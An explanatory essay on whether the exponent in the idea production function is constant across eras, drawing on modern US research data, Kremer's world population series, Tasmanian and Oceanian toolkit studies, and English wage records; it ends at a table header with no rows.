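# Are the Returns to Producing New Ideas Constant Across Economic Eras?

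## The equation for producing ideas and what it means for its exponent to be constant

Much of growth economics traces the rise in output per person over decades and centuries to ideas, such as designs, recipes, crop varieties, and ways of organizing work. Ideas are nonrival, which means any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. Once the code is written, a million workers can run it, but they still need a million computers. Because ideas are nonrival, average income depends on the total stock of ideas and not on ideas per person, so a theory of growth needs to explain how quickly people add to that stock.

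The usual account of how ideas are produced is a single equation, the idea production function, which relates the pace of technological progress to the research people do and the technology they already have. Its exponent, φ (phi), describes how existing technology affects the search for more. Economists usually treat φ as a constant, but their values for it differ widely. A model of 10,000 years of history uses about 0.5, and American data from the twentieth century give about −2.1. At face value, the first number means that past discoveries made later invention easier, and the second means that they made it harder. Either φ changed at some point, or the two numbers measure different things, or another part of the equation changed and the change was wrongly attributed to φ.

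### The terms of the equation

The equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the level of technology, the stock of useful ideas measured by its effect on output. Economists can't observe it directly, so they usually use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour, capital and land don't explain. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per unit of time.

L is the research input. For a modern economy, it can be a count of researchers or a sum of money. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides American investment in "intellectual property products" by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Early societies left no research budgets, so L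 is normally their whole population.

The crowding exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the flow of new technology. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers raises the flow by only 41%, because some of them work on the same discovery. The research multiplier δ (delta) scales the flow up or down. Anything that makes research more effective at a given L and A, such as printing or better laboratories, can be represented by a higher δ.

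That leaves φ. The table shows what different values imply when A doubles, with λ set to 1.

| φ | Yearly addition to A per researcher | Research needed to keep A growing at the same percentage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubles | the same as before |
| 0.5 | rises 41% | 1.4 times as much |
| 0 | does not change | 2 times as much |
| −2.1 | falls 77% | 8.6 times as much |

The row for 0.5 explains much of the confusion about whether ideas are "getting harder to find". With φ at 0.5, each researcher adds more to A every year in absolute terms but less in percentage terms, so whether ideas get easier or harder to find depends on what one counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count in percentages, defining one idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed proportion. They admit that this is a convenience and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting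 harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objected to using the percentage specification as the benchmark. The objection has force for values of φ between 0 and 1, but much less for a value near −2, where, as Jones points out, even unit improvements in productivity become harder to achieve.

### From Romer's constant growth to Jones's objection

Most later work descends from a model the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, in which φ and λ both equal 1. A is the number of designs, and every researcher can use all of them for free, so a researcher with twice as many designs produces new ones twice as fast. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δL, so a fixed number of researchers produces a fixed percentage growth rate for ever.

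Romer chose the linear form partly because it made the mathematics tractable, and he did not claim to have measured it. He also saw nothing in recent history to suggest that research opportunities were diminishing. With this form, growth equals δL, so a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate, and an economy whose research workforce keeps expanding should grow faster and faster. Economists call this dependence of growth on the number of researchers the scale effect.

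Charles Jones's *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) argued that the scale effect predicted by Romer's model conflicts with the record of the industrialized economies, and proposed a modified version of the model. His *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) reported that the share of American workers in research and development roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, while growth in income per person stayed about where it had been for 125 years. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, American research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while TFP growth, if anything, slowed.

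Jones solved this problem by allowing φ to be less than 1, which led to the theory called semi-endogenous growth. In this theory, research still drives progress, but sustaining a constant growth rate requires research effort to keep growing. A permanent research subsidy therefore makes the economy permanently richer than it would have been, but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

Several economists tried to keep Romer's φ = 1 by applying it to individual products. If a larger economy has more product lines, extra researchers spread out over them and the number working on each stays about the same. Aggregate research productivity would then appear to fall even if it were constant within each line. Bloom and colleagues collected data on particular crops, computer chips, medical treatments and firms largely to check this, and in nearly every case they found that productivity fell within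 product lines too. So φ = 1 looks wrong for modern research at either level, but any value below 1 remains possible.

### Steady growth

The link between φ and the growth rate takes a few lines to derive. Write g_A for the growth rate of technology and divide both sides of the equation by A:

g_A = δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1)

Now suppose technology grows at a steady percentage rate. The left-hand side is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. With δ fixed, L^λ grows at the rate λ · g_L, where g_L is the growth rate of research input, and A^(φ−1) shrinks at the rate (1−φ) · g_A. These have to cancel:

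λ · g_L = (1−φ) · g_A

and therefore

g_A = λ · g_L / (1−φ)

The ratio λ/(1−φ) is r, the returns to research. Once growth is steady, each one percent of growth in research input produces r percent growth in technology. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate the equation, notes that r governs the long-run behaviour of any growth model that contains it.

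Suppose λ = 1 and research input grows 4% a year, close to the 4.3% that Bloom and colleagues find for the United States since the 1930s. If φ = 0.5, then r is 2 and technology grows 8% a year, doubling in about nine years. If φ = −2.1, then r is about 0.32 and technology grows about 1.3% a year, doubling in a little over fifty. No rich country has had TFP growth near 8% over any long period, so anyone who wants to apply φ = 0.5 to the modern economy has to explain why growth has been so much slower.

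The formula yields only the ratio λ/(1 − φ). Growth of 1.3% from research growth of 4% fits λ = 1 with φ = −2.1 as well as it fits λ = 0.5 with φ = −0.55. Jones says he assumes λ = 1 when he derives a φ of roughly −2 from the American aggregate data. A good part of any disagreement over φ could therefore be a disagreement over λ.

The other limit is that growth has to be steady, or close to it, and reaching that state can take a long time. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the working-paper version of the 2022 review, calculated how long an economy growing at 2% takes to get halfway back to a steady rate of 1%. With φ = −2 it takes 14 years. With φ = 0.8, a value that fits computer chips, it takes 203 years. The same formula gives about 80 years for φ = 0.5. So if φ is as high as 0.5, a few decades of data are rather weak evidence about r, because for most of that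 time growth still depends on where the economy started.

### Constant productivity, constant multiplier, constant exponent

When people say that the returns to producing ideas are or are not constant, they may be referring to any of three quantities: research productivity, δ, or φ. Research productivity here means the growth rate of technology divided by research input, g_A/L. It is the easiest of the three to measure and the one that headlines report.

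An invented economy with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5 shows how the three come apart.

| Situation | L | A | δ | Growth of A per year | Growth per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1 | 0.0002 | 2% | 0.02% |
| About 70 years later | 200 | 4 | 0.0002 | 2% | 0.01% |
| The same date, with research twice as effective | 200 | 4 | 0.0004 | 4% | 0.02% |

Research productivity halves between the first row and the second because φ is below 1, even though δ and φ stay the same. In the last row, an improvement in how people do research has doubled δ, which returns research productivity to its starting value. Someone who saw only the first and last rows would conclude that productivity never fell and that φ must be 1, although φ was 0.5 throughout.

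Bloom and colleagues find that American research productivity fell 41-fold after the 1930s. This is strong evidence against constant research productivity, but it is not evidence that φ changed, because a constant φ of −2 would also produce such a fall. Crowding alone does not explain the fall. With φ = 1 and λ = 0.5, a 23-fold rise in researchers would cut productivity per researcher by a factor of nearly five, but it would also raise the growth rate nearly fivefold, and the growth rate did not rise.

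A drifting δ is harder to rule out. If δ changes at a steady rate g_δ, the condition for steady growth becomes

(1−φ) · g_A = λ · g_L + g_δ

An economist who overlooks the drift in δ will report an exponent equal to the true φ plus g_δ/g_A. Suppose the true φ is 0.5, λ is 1 and research input grows 4% a year. If δ falls by about 3.4% a year, technology grows at 1.3%, and the economist reports φ = −2.1. The two values that open the puzzle are compatible with one unchanging exponent, provided research became steadily less effective for reasons unconnected with the difficulty of the ideas. The required decline is very large, because δ would have to fall by a factor of about 15 over eighty years, even though that period brought the electronic computer and the internet. A smaller decline could still account for part of the gap.

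### Why φ depends on the units of technology

Length is the same length in feet or metres, and changing from one to the other multiplies every measurement by a constant. A change of that kind in A alters δ and leaves φ alone. Measures of technology often differ in a more troublesome way, by a power. Suppose one study uses A and another uses B = A^σ, so that B grows σ percent whenever A grows one percent. Then

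dB/dt = σ · A^(σ−1) · dA/dt = σδ · L^λ · A^(σ+φ−1)

Replacing A with B^(1/σ) turns this into

dB/dt = σδ · L^λ · B^(1 − (1−φ)/σ)

The second study keeps the form of the first study's equation but replaces 1−φ with (1−φ)/σ. The two studies report different exponents for the same history and the same research.

This happens with ordinary data. Economists sometimes express TFP as a multiplier on labour alone and sometimes on output as a whole. If capital's exponent in production is one third, the output version equals the labour version raised to the power two thirds. A φ of −2 in labour units then becomes −3.5 in output units. Turning a φ of 0.5 into −2.1 requires a σ of about 0.16, meaning that one measure grows roughly six times as fast as the other. That is a large difference for a change of units, but a count of inventions could plausibly grow about that much faster than their combined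 effect on output.

The choice of units can determine whether φ is constant at all, as well as its value. Suppose technology is measured in steps, each of which raises productivity by the same percentage. The number of steps taken, N, is then proportional to the logarithm of A. If the equation holds for A with φ = −2, it cannot hold for N with any fixed exponent. The exponent measured locally would be about −7 once productivity has risen tenfold and about −14 once it has risen a hundredfold. Erdil and colleagues suggest, as a working rule, choosing the version of A for which exponential growth in research should eventually lead to exponential growth in A. This rule is sensible, but it assumes the pattern that one might have hoped to test.

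Studies can be compared through a combination of parameters that does not depend on the units. If output is proportional to A^σ when other inputs are held fixed, that combination is

σ · r = σλ/(1−φ)

This combination gives the percentage rise in output, at given inputs, that eventually follows from a one percent rise in research. Measuring ideas by a power of A instead of A itself changes σ and 1−φ by the same factor, which cancels, so the combination stays the same. Jones uses a value of one third for the United States but concedes that other values are possible. If a study measures A by its effect on output, σ is 1 and the combination equals r. Two such studies can be fairly compared on r, but they can be fairly compared on φ only if they also use the same λ.

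Even then, the studies have to define research and technology the same way. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a young field, a narrow measure of L can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing, which lowers the estimate of r. On the output side, Jones attributes about 0.3 points of the 1.3% yearly growth in American TFP since the 1950s to people and capital moving to where they were more productive, for example as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, though he calls the figure rough. If those 0.3 points did not come from ideas, the implied φ drops from about −2.1 to −3, assuming research grows 4% a year and λ = 1.

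### What φ might be a property of

If a definite φ remains after all such corrections, it could describe the ideas themselves. On this view, nature and logic fix how hard each possible discovery is to reach, and φ measures how the difficulty changes as people make more discoveries. The best-known version is fishing out, in which people find the easiest ideas first and leave the harder ones. Or φ could describe how people happen to do research, including their training, funding, team sizes and the rules they work under.

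If φ depends only on the ideas being sought, any two research systems that face the same frontier should show the same exponent. One system may be far better than the other, but its advantage should appear in δ, as a constant multiple. A reform would then raise the pace of discovery once, and the research needed for each further percentage gain would keep climbing as steeply as before. Exponents should differ between fields, since chips and maize need not be equally hard to improve. They might also differ between eras, if people in one era were exploring a richer part of the space of ideas. A change in φ over the centuries would therefore be evidence against a constant exponent, but not against the view that ideas determine it.

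If φ comes from the way people do research, it should change when that way changes, even if the level of technology, A, stays the same. The better of two research systems would pull further ahead as technology advanced, because the research effort it needs would rise less steeply. Breaks in the data should line up with changes in institutions rather than with particular levels of technology. The burden of knowledge, the growing amount a person must learn before reaching the research frontier, falls between this view and the view that φ comes from the ideas themselves. The ideas determine how much there is to learn, but how heavy a burden that is depends on who is learning and how long they live.

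A single country's history can hardly separate these views, because technology and institutions change together. If research rules grow more burdensome as technology advances, so that δ falls in proportion to A^(−k), the data will show a constant exponent of φ − k. That exponent would look like a law of nature even though a legislature could change it. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret, because ideas cross borders. As Jones remarks, nobody thinks Singapore or Luxembourg grows only because of what its own researchers discover, so a country's growth rate is weak evidence of how well its own laboratories work.

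## Estimates from foraging and farming societies

Evidence on how foragers and early farmers produced ideas comes mainly from traces of their population size and, in some places, of the tools they used.

Before industrialization, better technology mostly increased population rather than income per person. A new crop raised incomes for a while, more children survived, and the growing population crowded the land until incomes fell back to about where they had been. Economists call this a Malthusian economy. In such an economy, population can serve as a proxy for both technology and research input, because it reflects how many people the existing technology can support and how many might improve it.

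### From population growth to φ

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) turned this reasoning into a test. Suppose output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land, and let γ be the land share, the exponent on land. With the amount of land set to 1, income per person is

y = A · p^(−γ)

Population grows when y is above some level ȳ and shrinks when y is below it, so it settles where y = ȳ. Rearranging gives

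A = ȳ · p^γ

The land share, γ, therefore determines how much technology must improve to support a larger population. Supporting twice as many people requires a 26% improvement if γ is one third, but only 7% if γ is 0.1.

In growth rates, the same relation is g_A = γ · g_p. With population as the research input, the idea production function gives g_A = δ · p^λ · A^(φ−1). Replacing A with ȳ · p^γ and dividing by γ gives

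g_p = (δ · ȳ^(φ−1) / γ) · p^(λ − γ(1−φ))

The expression in the first bracket is constant if δ is. So the growth rate of population is proportional to population raised to a power b, where

b = λ − γ(1−φ)

The exponent includes λ because more people have more ideas, and γ(1−φ) because a larger population also has more advanced technology, which makes the next percentage gain harder to achieve if φ is below 1.

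Kremer starts with Romer's values, λ = φ = 1, which make b equal to 1. The population growth rate is then proportional to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Kremer's other case, φ = 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to A, and b is 1 − γ. If γ, the land share, is one third, b is 2/3. Kremer considers one third a high estimate because landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies do some non-agricultural work. In a version with capital and a land share of 0.1, b is 0.9. The table also includes the two values of φ from the start of the puzzle, with λ set to 1.

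| φ | b if γ = 1/3 | b if γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| −2.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

With a land share of 0.1, b hardly depends on φ. Population growth would accelerate strongly even at φ = −2.1, because small technological gains are enough to feed many more people. b equals λ(1 − γ/r), where r is the returns to research and γ is the land share, so b is positive whenever r exceeds γ. Accelerating population growth is therefore evidence that r exceeds the land share, but even fairly low returns would meet that condition.

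Converting b back to φ also magnifies any error in b, because φ = 1 − (λ − b)/γ. An error of 0.1 in b becomes an error of 0.3 in φ if γ is one third, and an error of 1 if γ is 0.1.

### A million years of population

Kremer combined several published series into estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990. The table gives some of these estimates. Its last column is the growth rate divided by the population, which should be constant if b is 1.

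| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate | Yearly growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 9.9% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.71% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
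| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

Across all 37 periods, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster per year. The fitted line passes very close to the origin, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population. Two of three alternative population series gave nearly the same slope, and the third gave a steeper one. When Kremer estimated b instead of fixing it, the four estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, with standard errors of about 0.1.

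Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that φ is not far below 1 unless λ is above 1, which would mean that people are more inventive in larger populations. Kremer allows for this, citing the concentration of innovation in cities. He combined b = 1 with modern growth rates to get a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2, but this calculation assumes that the same equation holds for both eras.

The value of b alone cannot identify φ. As Kremer points out, population growth would also be proportional to population if people had no effect on invention (λ = 0) and φ were about 4. Kremer rejects this possibility because the doubling of technology after the Second World War would then have raised technology's growth rate eightfold. The argument is convincing, but it uses modern data to rule out an explanation of ancient history.

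The fit is also much worse for early history than the regression results suggest. Between 4000 BC and AD 1, population rose 24-fold while its growth rate, if anything, fell slightly. This barely affects the regressions, because early growth rates are so close to zero that even a tenfold error in predicting them adds almost nothing to the total error. The slope comes mainly from the last few centuries, when both population and its growth rate rose a great deal.

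Kremer tested whether the relation holds in shorter samples. When every period counts equally, population becomes a statistically significant predictor by 4000 BC and remains one until the Roman Empire begins to decline in the second century. It is significant again in 1000 and 1100, before the Mongol conquests and the Black Death interrupt the relation. The relation fails again between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated Central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell. If longer periods get more weight, which is reasonable because shocks average out over them, population stays significant from 4000 BC onward.

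Kremer's other defence is that growth rose over very long spans, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. Growth did accelerate before industry, but it only doubled while the typical population was about twelve times larger in the later span, which implies a b of roughly 0.3. With λ = 1 and γ = 1/3, that puts φ near −1. This estimate is crude because plagues and wars held down growth in the later span, but it suggests that the high values of φ that people infer from the population record depend heavily on including the industrial era.

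Kremer also found some evidence of a break around 1800 in samples that end in 1960, and offered two explanations. Social and economic changes may have made each person more productive at research, which would be a rise in δ. Or a cluster of related inventions may have made one another easier to find, which would be a period of high φ. Population data can't distinguish the two. The method stops working from the 1960s, because rising incomes began to lower birth rates and better technology no longer led to more people.

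### Regions isolated by rising seas

Kremer's second test compares societies that could not learn from one another. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded several land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more potential inventors and should have been ahead by 1500.

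| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World (Eurasia and Africa) | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not given |

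The regions' technological ranking matches their ranking by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

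That calculation assumes the regions had no other relevant differences, but they had many. Eurasia had nearly all the large animals that people have domesticated, along with the wild ancestors of wheat and barley. The Americas had far fewer such animals, and Australia had none. Ranking the regions by domesticable species would give much the same order as ranking them by land area, and five regions are too few to separate the two explanations. Kremer adds that land quality and the dates of separation differed, and that technology spread slowly within regions. There was little contact across the Sahara, for example, so the Old World was not really one pool of inventors.

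The model also fails to match the sizes of the gaps between regions. It correctly implies that Australia and Tasmania would have similar densities despite a hundredfold difference in area, but it predicts a population for the Americas that is less than a sixth of the actual figure. Matching the Old World's density would require population to have an effect on growth more than six times as strong as the one in the world series. Kremer can reduce this discrepancy by assuming more people in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

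Even a perfect match would provide little information about φ. In this model, population density in a region with land area T grows in proportion to T^λ, so density grows faster in larger regions whenever λ is positive, whatever the value of φ. Only the exact sizes of the gaps between regions could help estimate φ, and the model predicts those least accurately. The economist David Romer pointed out to Kremer that a φ above 1 with a λ below 1 would fit the Americas better, though such values conflict with modern data.

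### Tasmania and the loss of skills

Flinders Island and Tasmania raise a possibility that the basic equation leaves out, which is that people can lose technology as well as gain it. Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which isolation itself caused such losses. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or insight, and a larger group is more likely to contain one of those few. The average change in skill z per generation is

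Δz = −c + s · (0.58 + ln N)

Here c is the typical loss in copying, s is the spread of learners' results, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. Skill declines when N is below a critical value.

Because N enters as a logarithm, large changes in population have modest effects. A group needs about 600 people to maintain the skill if c is 7 times s, and about 670,000 if c is 14 times s. The gain per generation doesn't depend on the skill already reached. In terms of the idea production function, φ is 0 if z is the level of technology and 1 if z is its logarithm, so the φ implied by the model depends on how skill is measured.

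Vaesen, Collard and colleagues criticize the model at length in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that its result depends on how people learn. In their simulations, population size had no effect when children copied only their parents or when everyone copied the most common behaviour, and they argue that learning from parents dominates in small societies. They also dispute the history of Tasmania. Bone points are the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a bone and grinding the end. Afterwards Tasmanians still made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make.

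Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the original paper had already covered learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction of the time, change is slower, but the critical population stays the same. The population effect disappears only if that fraction is exactly zero. They also cite fieldwork in which young foragers learn first from their parents and later from better hunters or healers. Their reply seems right on the theory, but they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), from Vaesen's side, called the Tasmanian effect a red herring in its subtitle. Tasmania is probably best treated as an unproven example of a mechanism that could operate elsewhere.

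### Toolkits in larger samples

Comparisons of many societies are more useful than one disputed case. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shore-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts. Islands suit the question because the sea limits, but does not prevent, borrowing between societies.

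Hunter-gatherers on the continents gave a different result. Mark Collard and colleagues examined 20 such groups and found that climate and plant productivity predicted toolkits, but population did not. They used climate and plant productivity as measures of the risk that food would run out. The same team later tested 40 farming and herding societies and found that population was the only significant predictor of both the number of tools and the number of parts. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, suggest three reasons for the contrast. Risk may matter more to people who depend on wild food. Foragers may share information more freely, which would offset their small populations. Or population may matter only above a threshold near the size of the largest forager group they studied, about 12,000 people.

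Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population alongside at least one other cause. Two found a population effect and six did not. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six reuse the same or very similar data and that one does not test the question. More importantly, they argue that the theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, which may be far larger than the few hundred in a local census. This is a fair point about continental foragers, but it is less persuasive because the same kind of census figures showed a population effect in the 40 farming and herding societies.

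Experiments have not settled the matter either. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups became better at tying knots, solving jigsaw puzzles or building virtual totem poles. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), however, paper planes improved over successive generations of participants when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when each saw two or four, possibly because they had too much to remember. These tasks last minutes or hours, so they are weak evidence about what a society can retain for centuries.

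### A worked derivation: what toolkits imply about r

If larger societies do keep larger toolkits, the steepness of the relation bears on r. Suppose people lose a constant fraction μ of their technology each year. The idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ − μ · A

In a steady state, gains equal losses, so

A^(1−φ) = (δ/μ) · L^λ

and therefore

A = (δ/μ)^(1/(1−φ)) · L^(λ/(1−φ))

The exponent on L is r. If one society has twice the population of another and both have reached their steady states, its technology should be 2^r times as large. Researchers can therefore estimate r by comparing many societies at a single point in time, without data on growth.

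Richard McElreath's *L13 Statistical Rethinking Winter 2019*, a statistics lecture, uses a special case of this model for the Oceanian toolkits. New tools arrive in proportion to a power of population, and a constant share of existing tools disappears. The number of existing tools does not affect the arrival of new ones, so φ is 0 and r equals λ. *God Spiked the Integers*, a worked version of McElreath's textbook chapter, estimates the exponent on population at 0.26 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.33) for islands with little outside contact and 0.29 (0.05 to 0.49) for islands with more.

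McElreath's assumption that φ is 0 does not affect the estimate of r, because the snapshot identifies only the ratio λ/(1−φ). If we instead assume that λ is 1, an r of 0.26 to 0.29 implies a φ of roughly −2.6. That is much closer to the value from twentieth-century America than to the 0.5 that people associate with the distant past.

The estimate is weak evidence. It is based on ten societies, and Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, strongly influences the fit. It also uses counts of tool types, which don't measure output. For the estimate to be consistent with φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, where r is 2, having 1% more tool types would have to raise output from the same labour and land by about 7%. That seems far too much for fishing gear, but the counts also miss improvements in tool quality and everything people knew about farming.

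Several other problems could push the estimate in either direction:

- Settlers brought tools with them, and small islands could copy larger neighbours. Both would make toolkits more alike than the steady state implies, so the true r would be higher.
- Larger populations may lose less, because more people know each skill. Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, assume that the loss rate is inversely proportional to population. The exponent on L then becomes (λ+1)/(1−φ), and with λ = 1 the true r is only half the measured slope.
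- Better tools also feed more people. If islands of equal size differed only in δ, the Malthusian relation A = ȳ · p^γ would produce a slope equal to the land share, whatever r was. The measured 0.26 to 0.29 lies between the two land shares that Kremer considers.

The toolkits therefore help test the idea that early societies must have had a high φ, but they do not give a reliable estimate of φ.

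### Ten thousand years of dated discoveries

A more direct approach is to count inventions and discoveries themselves. In *How does technology and population progress relate?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2016) assembled a series of major advances in science and technology over the last 10,000 years and compared it with population. They found several turning points, and the relation between population and the growth rate of technology was linear only within shorter periods. Advances per person rose and fell in waves. The latest wave began around the mid-sixteenth century, peaked in the early twentieth and has declined since.

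This is evidence against the simplest version of Kremer's model, in which λ and φ are both 1 and technological growth is proportional to population, but it is weaker evidence against a constant φ. If φ is below 1, the growth rate depends on the level of technology as well as on population, so there is no reason to expect a straight line. The waves in advances per person also look more like changes in δ than changes in φ, since productivity per person would not rise and fall repeatedly if both were constant. The result also depends on what counts as a major advance, because historians know much more about recent centuries.

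Dong and colleagues also report that past technological growth and the accumulated stock of technology both help to predict population growth. They conclude that progress depends on the achievements of earlier generations as well as on the people now alive. That may be true, but a Malthusian economy would also produce this result under any φ, because better technology there leads to more people.

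### How uncertain the ancient figures are

All the population-based estimates depend on numbers that nobody recorded. Population figures for years after about 200 BC draw partly on Roman and Chinese censuses, while earlier ones rest on archaeology and anthropology. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main source, a series by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, gives 7 million people, while an older series by Edward Deevey gives 86.5 million. The choice of series also affects the pattern of growth. In Deevey's figures, population grew 0.07% a year between 8000 and 4000 BC but only 0.01% a year over the next four millennia, so growth slowed sharply as population rose.

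Population estimates for the first millennium AD are not much better. McEvedy and Jones estimate that world population grew from 170 million to 265 million, or about 0.044% a year. The midpoints of John Durand's ranges are 300 million and 310 million, which is growth of about 0.003% a year. Because these growth rates differ by a factor of thirteen, an estimate of b from preindustrial data alone can be almost anything between zero and one.

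Kremer argues that random errors in the population estimates bias the results against the hypothesis. An estimate that is too low makes the population look smaller than it was and its later growth look faster. This holds for random errors but not for errors that run through a whole series because its compilers assumed a particular pattern of growth. Kremer considers these errors too, and judges that McEvedy and Jones had in mind a pattern of surges and plateaus, which would also bias their estimates against a smooth acceleration.

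Population growth rose from practically nothing in the Palaeolithic to more than half a percent a year by 1800, and no plausible revision of the figures would remove that acceleration. If δ was constant, r must have been greater than the land share. But δ probably wasn't constant, since larger populations also had cities, writing, trade and full-time craftsmen. If these raised δ in proportion to p^k, the exponent in the population data would be λ + k − γ(1−φ). Even a perfect census of the ancient world would give only that sum, so a high φ with no improvement in δ would be indistinguishable from a low φ with a large improvement.

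## Estimates from Britain before and during industrialization

British data offer a better chance than world data of distinguishing φ from changes in δ. English records cover both wages and population from the thirteenth century to the nineteenth, when the economy went from agrarian to industrial.

### Separating productivity from plague

Kremer's method assumes that income per person keeps returning to the same level, so that a larger population must mean better technology. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, drop that assumption and use wages. If land is fixed and employers compete for workers, the real wage is

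W = (1−γ) · A · p^(−γ)

where p is population and γ is again the land share. When plague kills part of the population, each survivor has more land to work and wages rise, although technology is no better. In growth rates,

g_A = g_W + γ · g_p

so anyone who knows γ can work out productivity growth from wages and population.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate γ from the Black Death of 1348, because it reduced the population for reasons unrelated to technology. They divide the rise in the wages of unskilled building workers between the 1340s and the 1360s by the fall in population, which gives 0.70. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level.

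Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the English population and real wages rose a great deal. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen again. In 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, which requires better technology or some other gain in productivity.

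The growth estimates depend on how much else the model includes.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600–1800 | 1810–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and population only | 0% a decade | 4% | 19% |
| With capital, constant land share | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, land share falling after 1760 (preferred) | 0% (−1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

The figures in brackets are 95% ranges. The first acceleration is dated to 1600, but that date is uncertain. In the simplest version, there is a 59% probability that it came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. Zero growth before 1600 is also hard to distinguish from very slow growth. Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply growth of about 0.4% a decade, which is within the range.

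Other scholars have reached different results from similar records. In Gregory Clark's productivity series, which combines wages, rents and returns on capital, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They attribute part of the difference to an error in an earlier version of Clark's series. Their result seems more plausible because Robert Allen's separate estimates for farming show an even larger rise.

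This work also bears on the evidence from ancient populations, because it found that population responded to income very slowly. After a plague, population took between 115 and 356 years to recover half its loss, depending on whether the model allows for changes in days worked. Population is therefore a poor proxy for technology over a century or two, though it may be adequate over millennia.

The other is a high land share, γ, which the preferred model estimates at 0.54 before industrialization, well above Kremer's one third. When δ is constant, accelerating population growth requires r to exceed the land share. The modern American r of about 0.32 exceeds a land share of 0.1 but is well below 0.54. If early economies depended on land as heavily as medieval England did, the acceleration of world population is much harder to reconcile with the modern exponent, unless δ was rising.

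### Whether one φ and one δ could produce the timing

The table below gives the idea production function's predictions for England with λ = 1, a fixed δ and several values of φ. The first result column is based on the assumptions that technology and population at their 1630 levels produce growth of 2% a decade, and that population between 1300 and 1600 averaged two thirds of its 1630 level. The second is based on assumed growth of 2% a decade in 1600–1800 and a typical population in 1810–1860 two and a half times as large as in the earlier period. England had 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860.

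| φ | Productivity in 1600 (1300 = 1) | Growth per decade, 1810–1860 |
|---|---|---|
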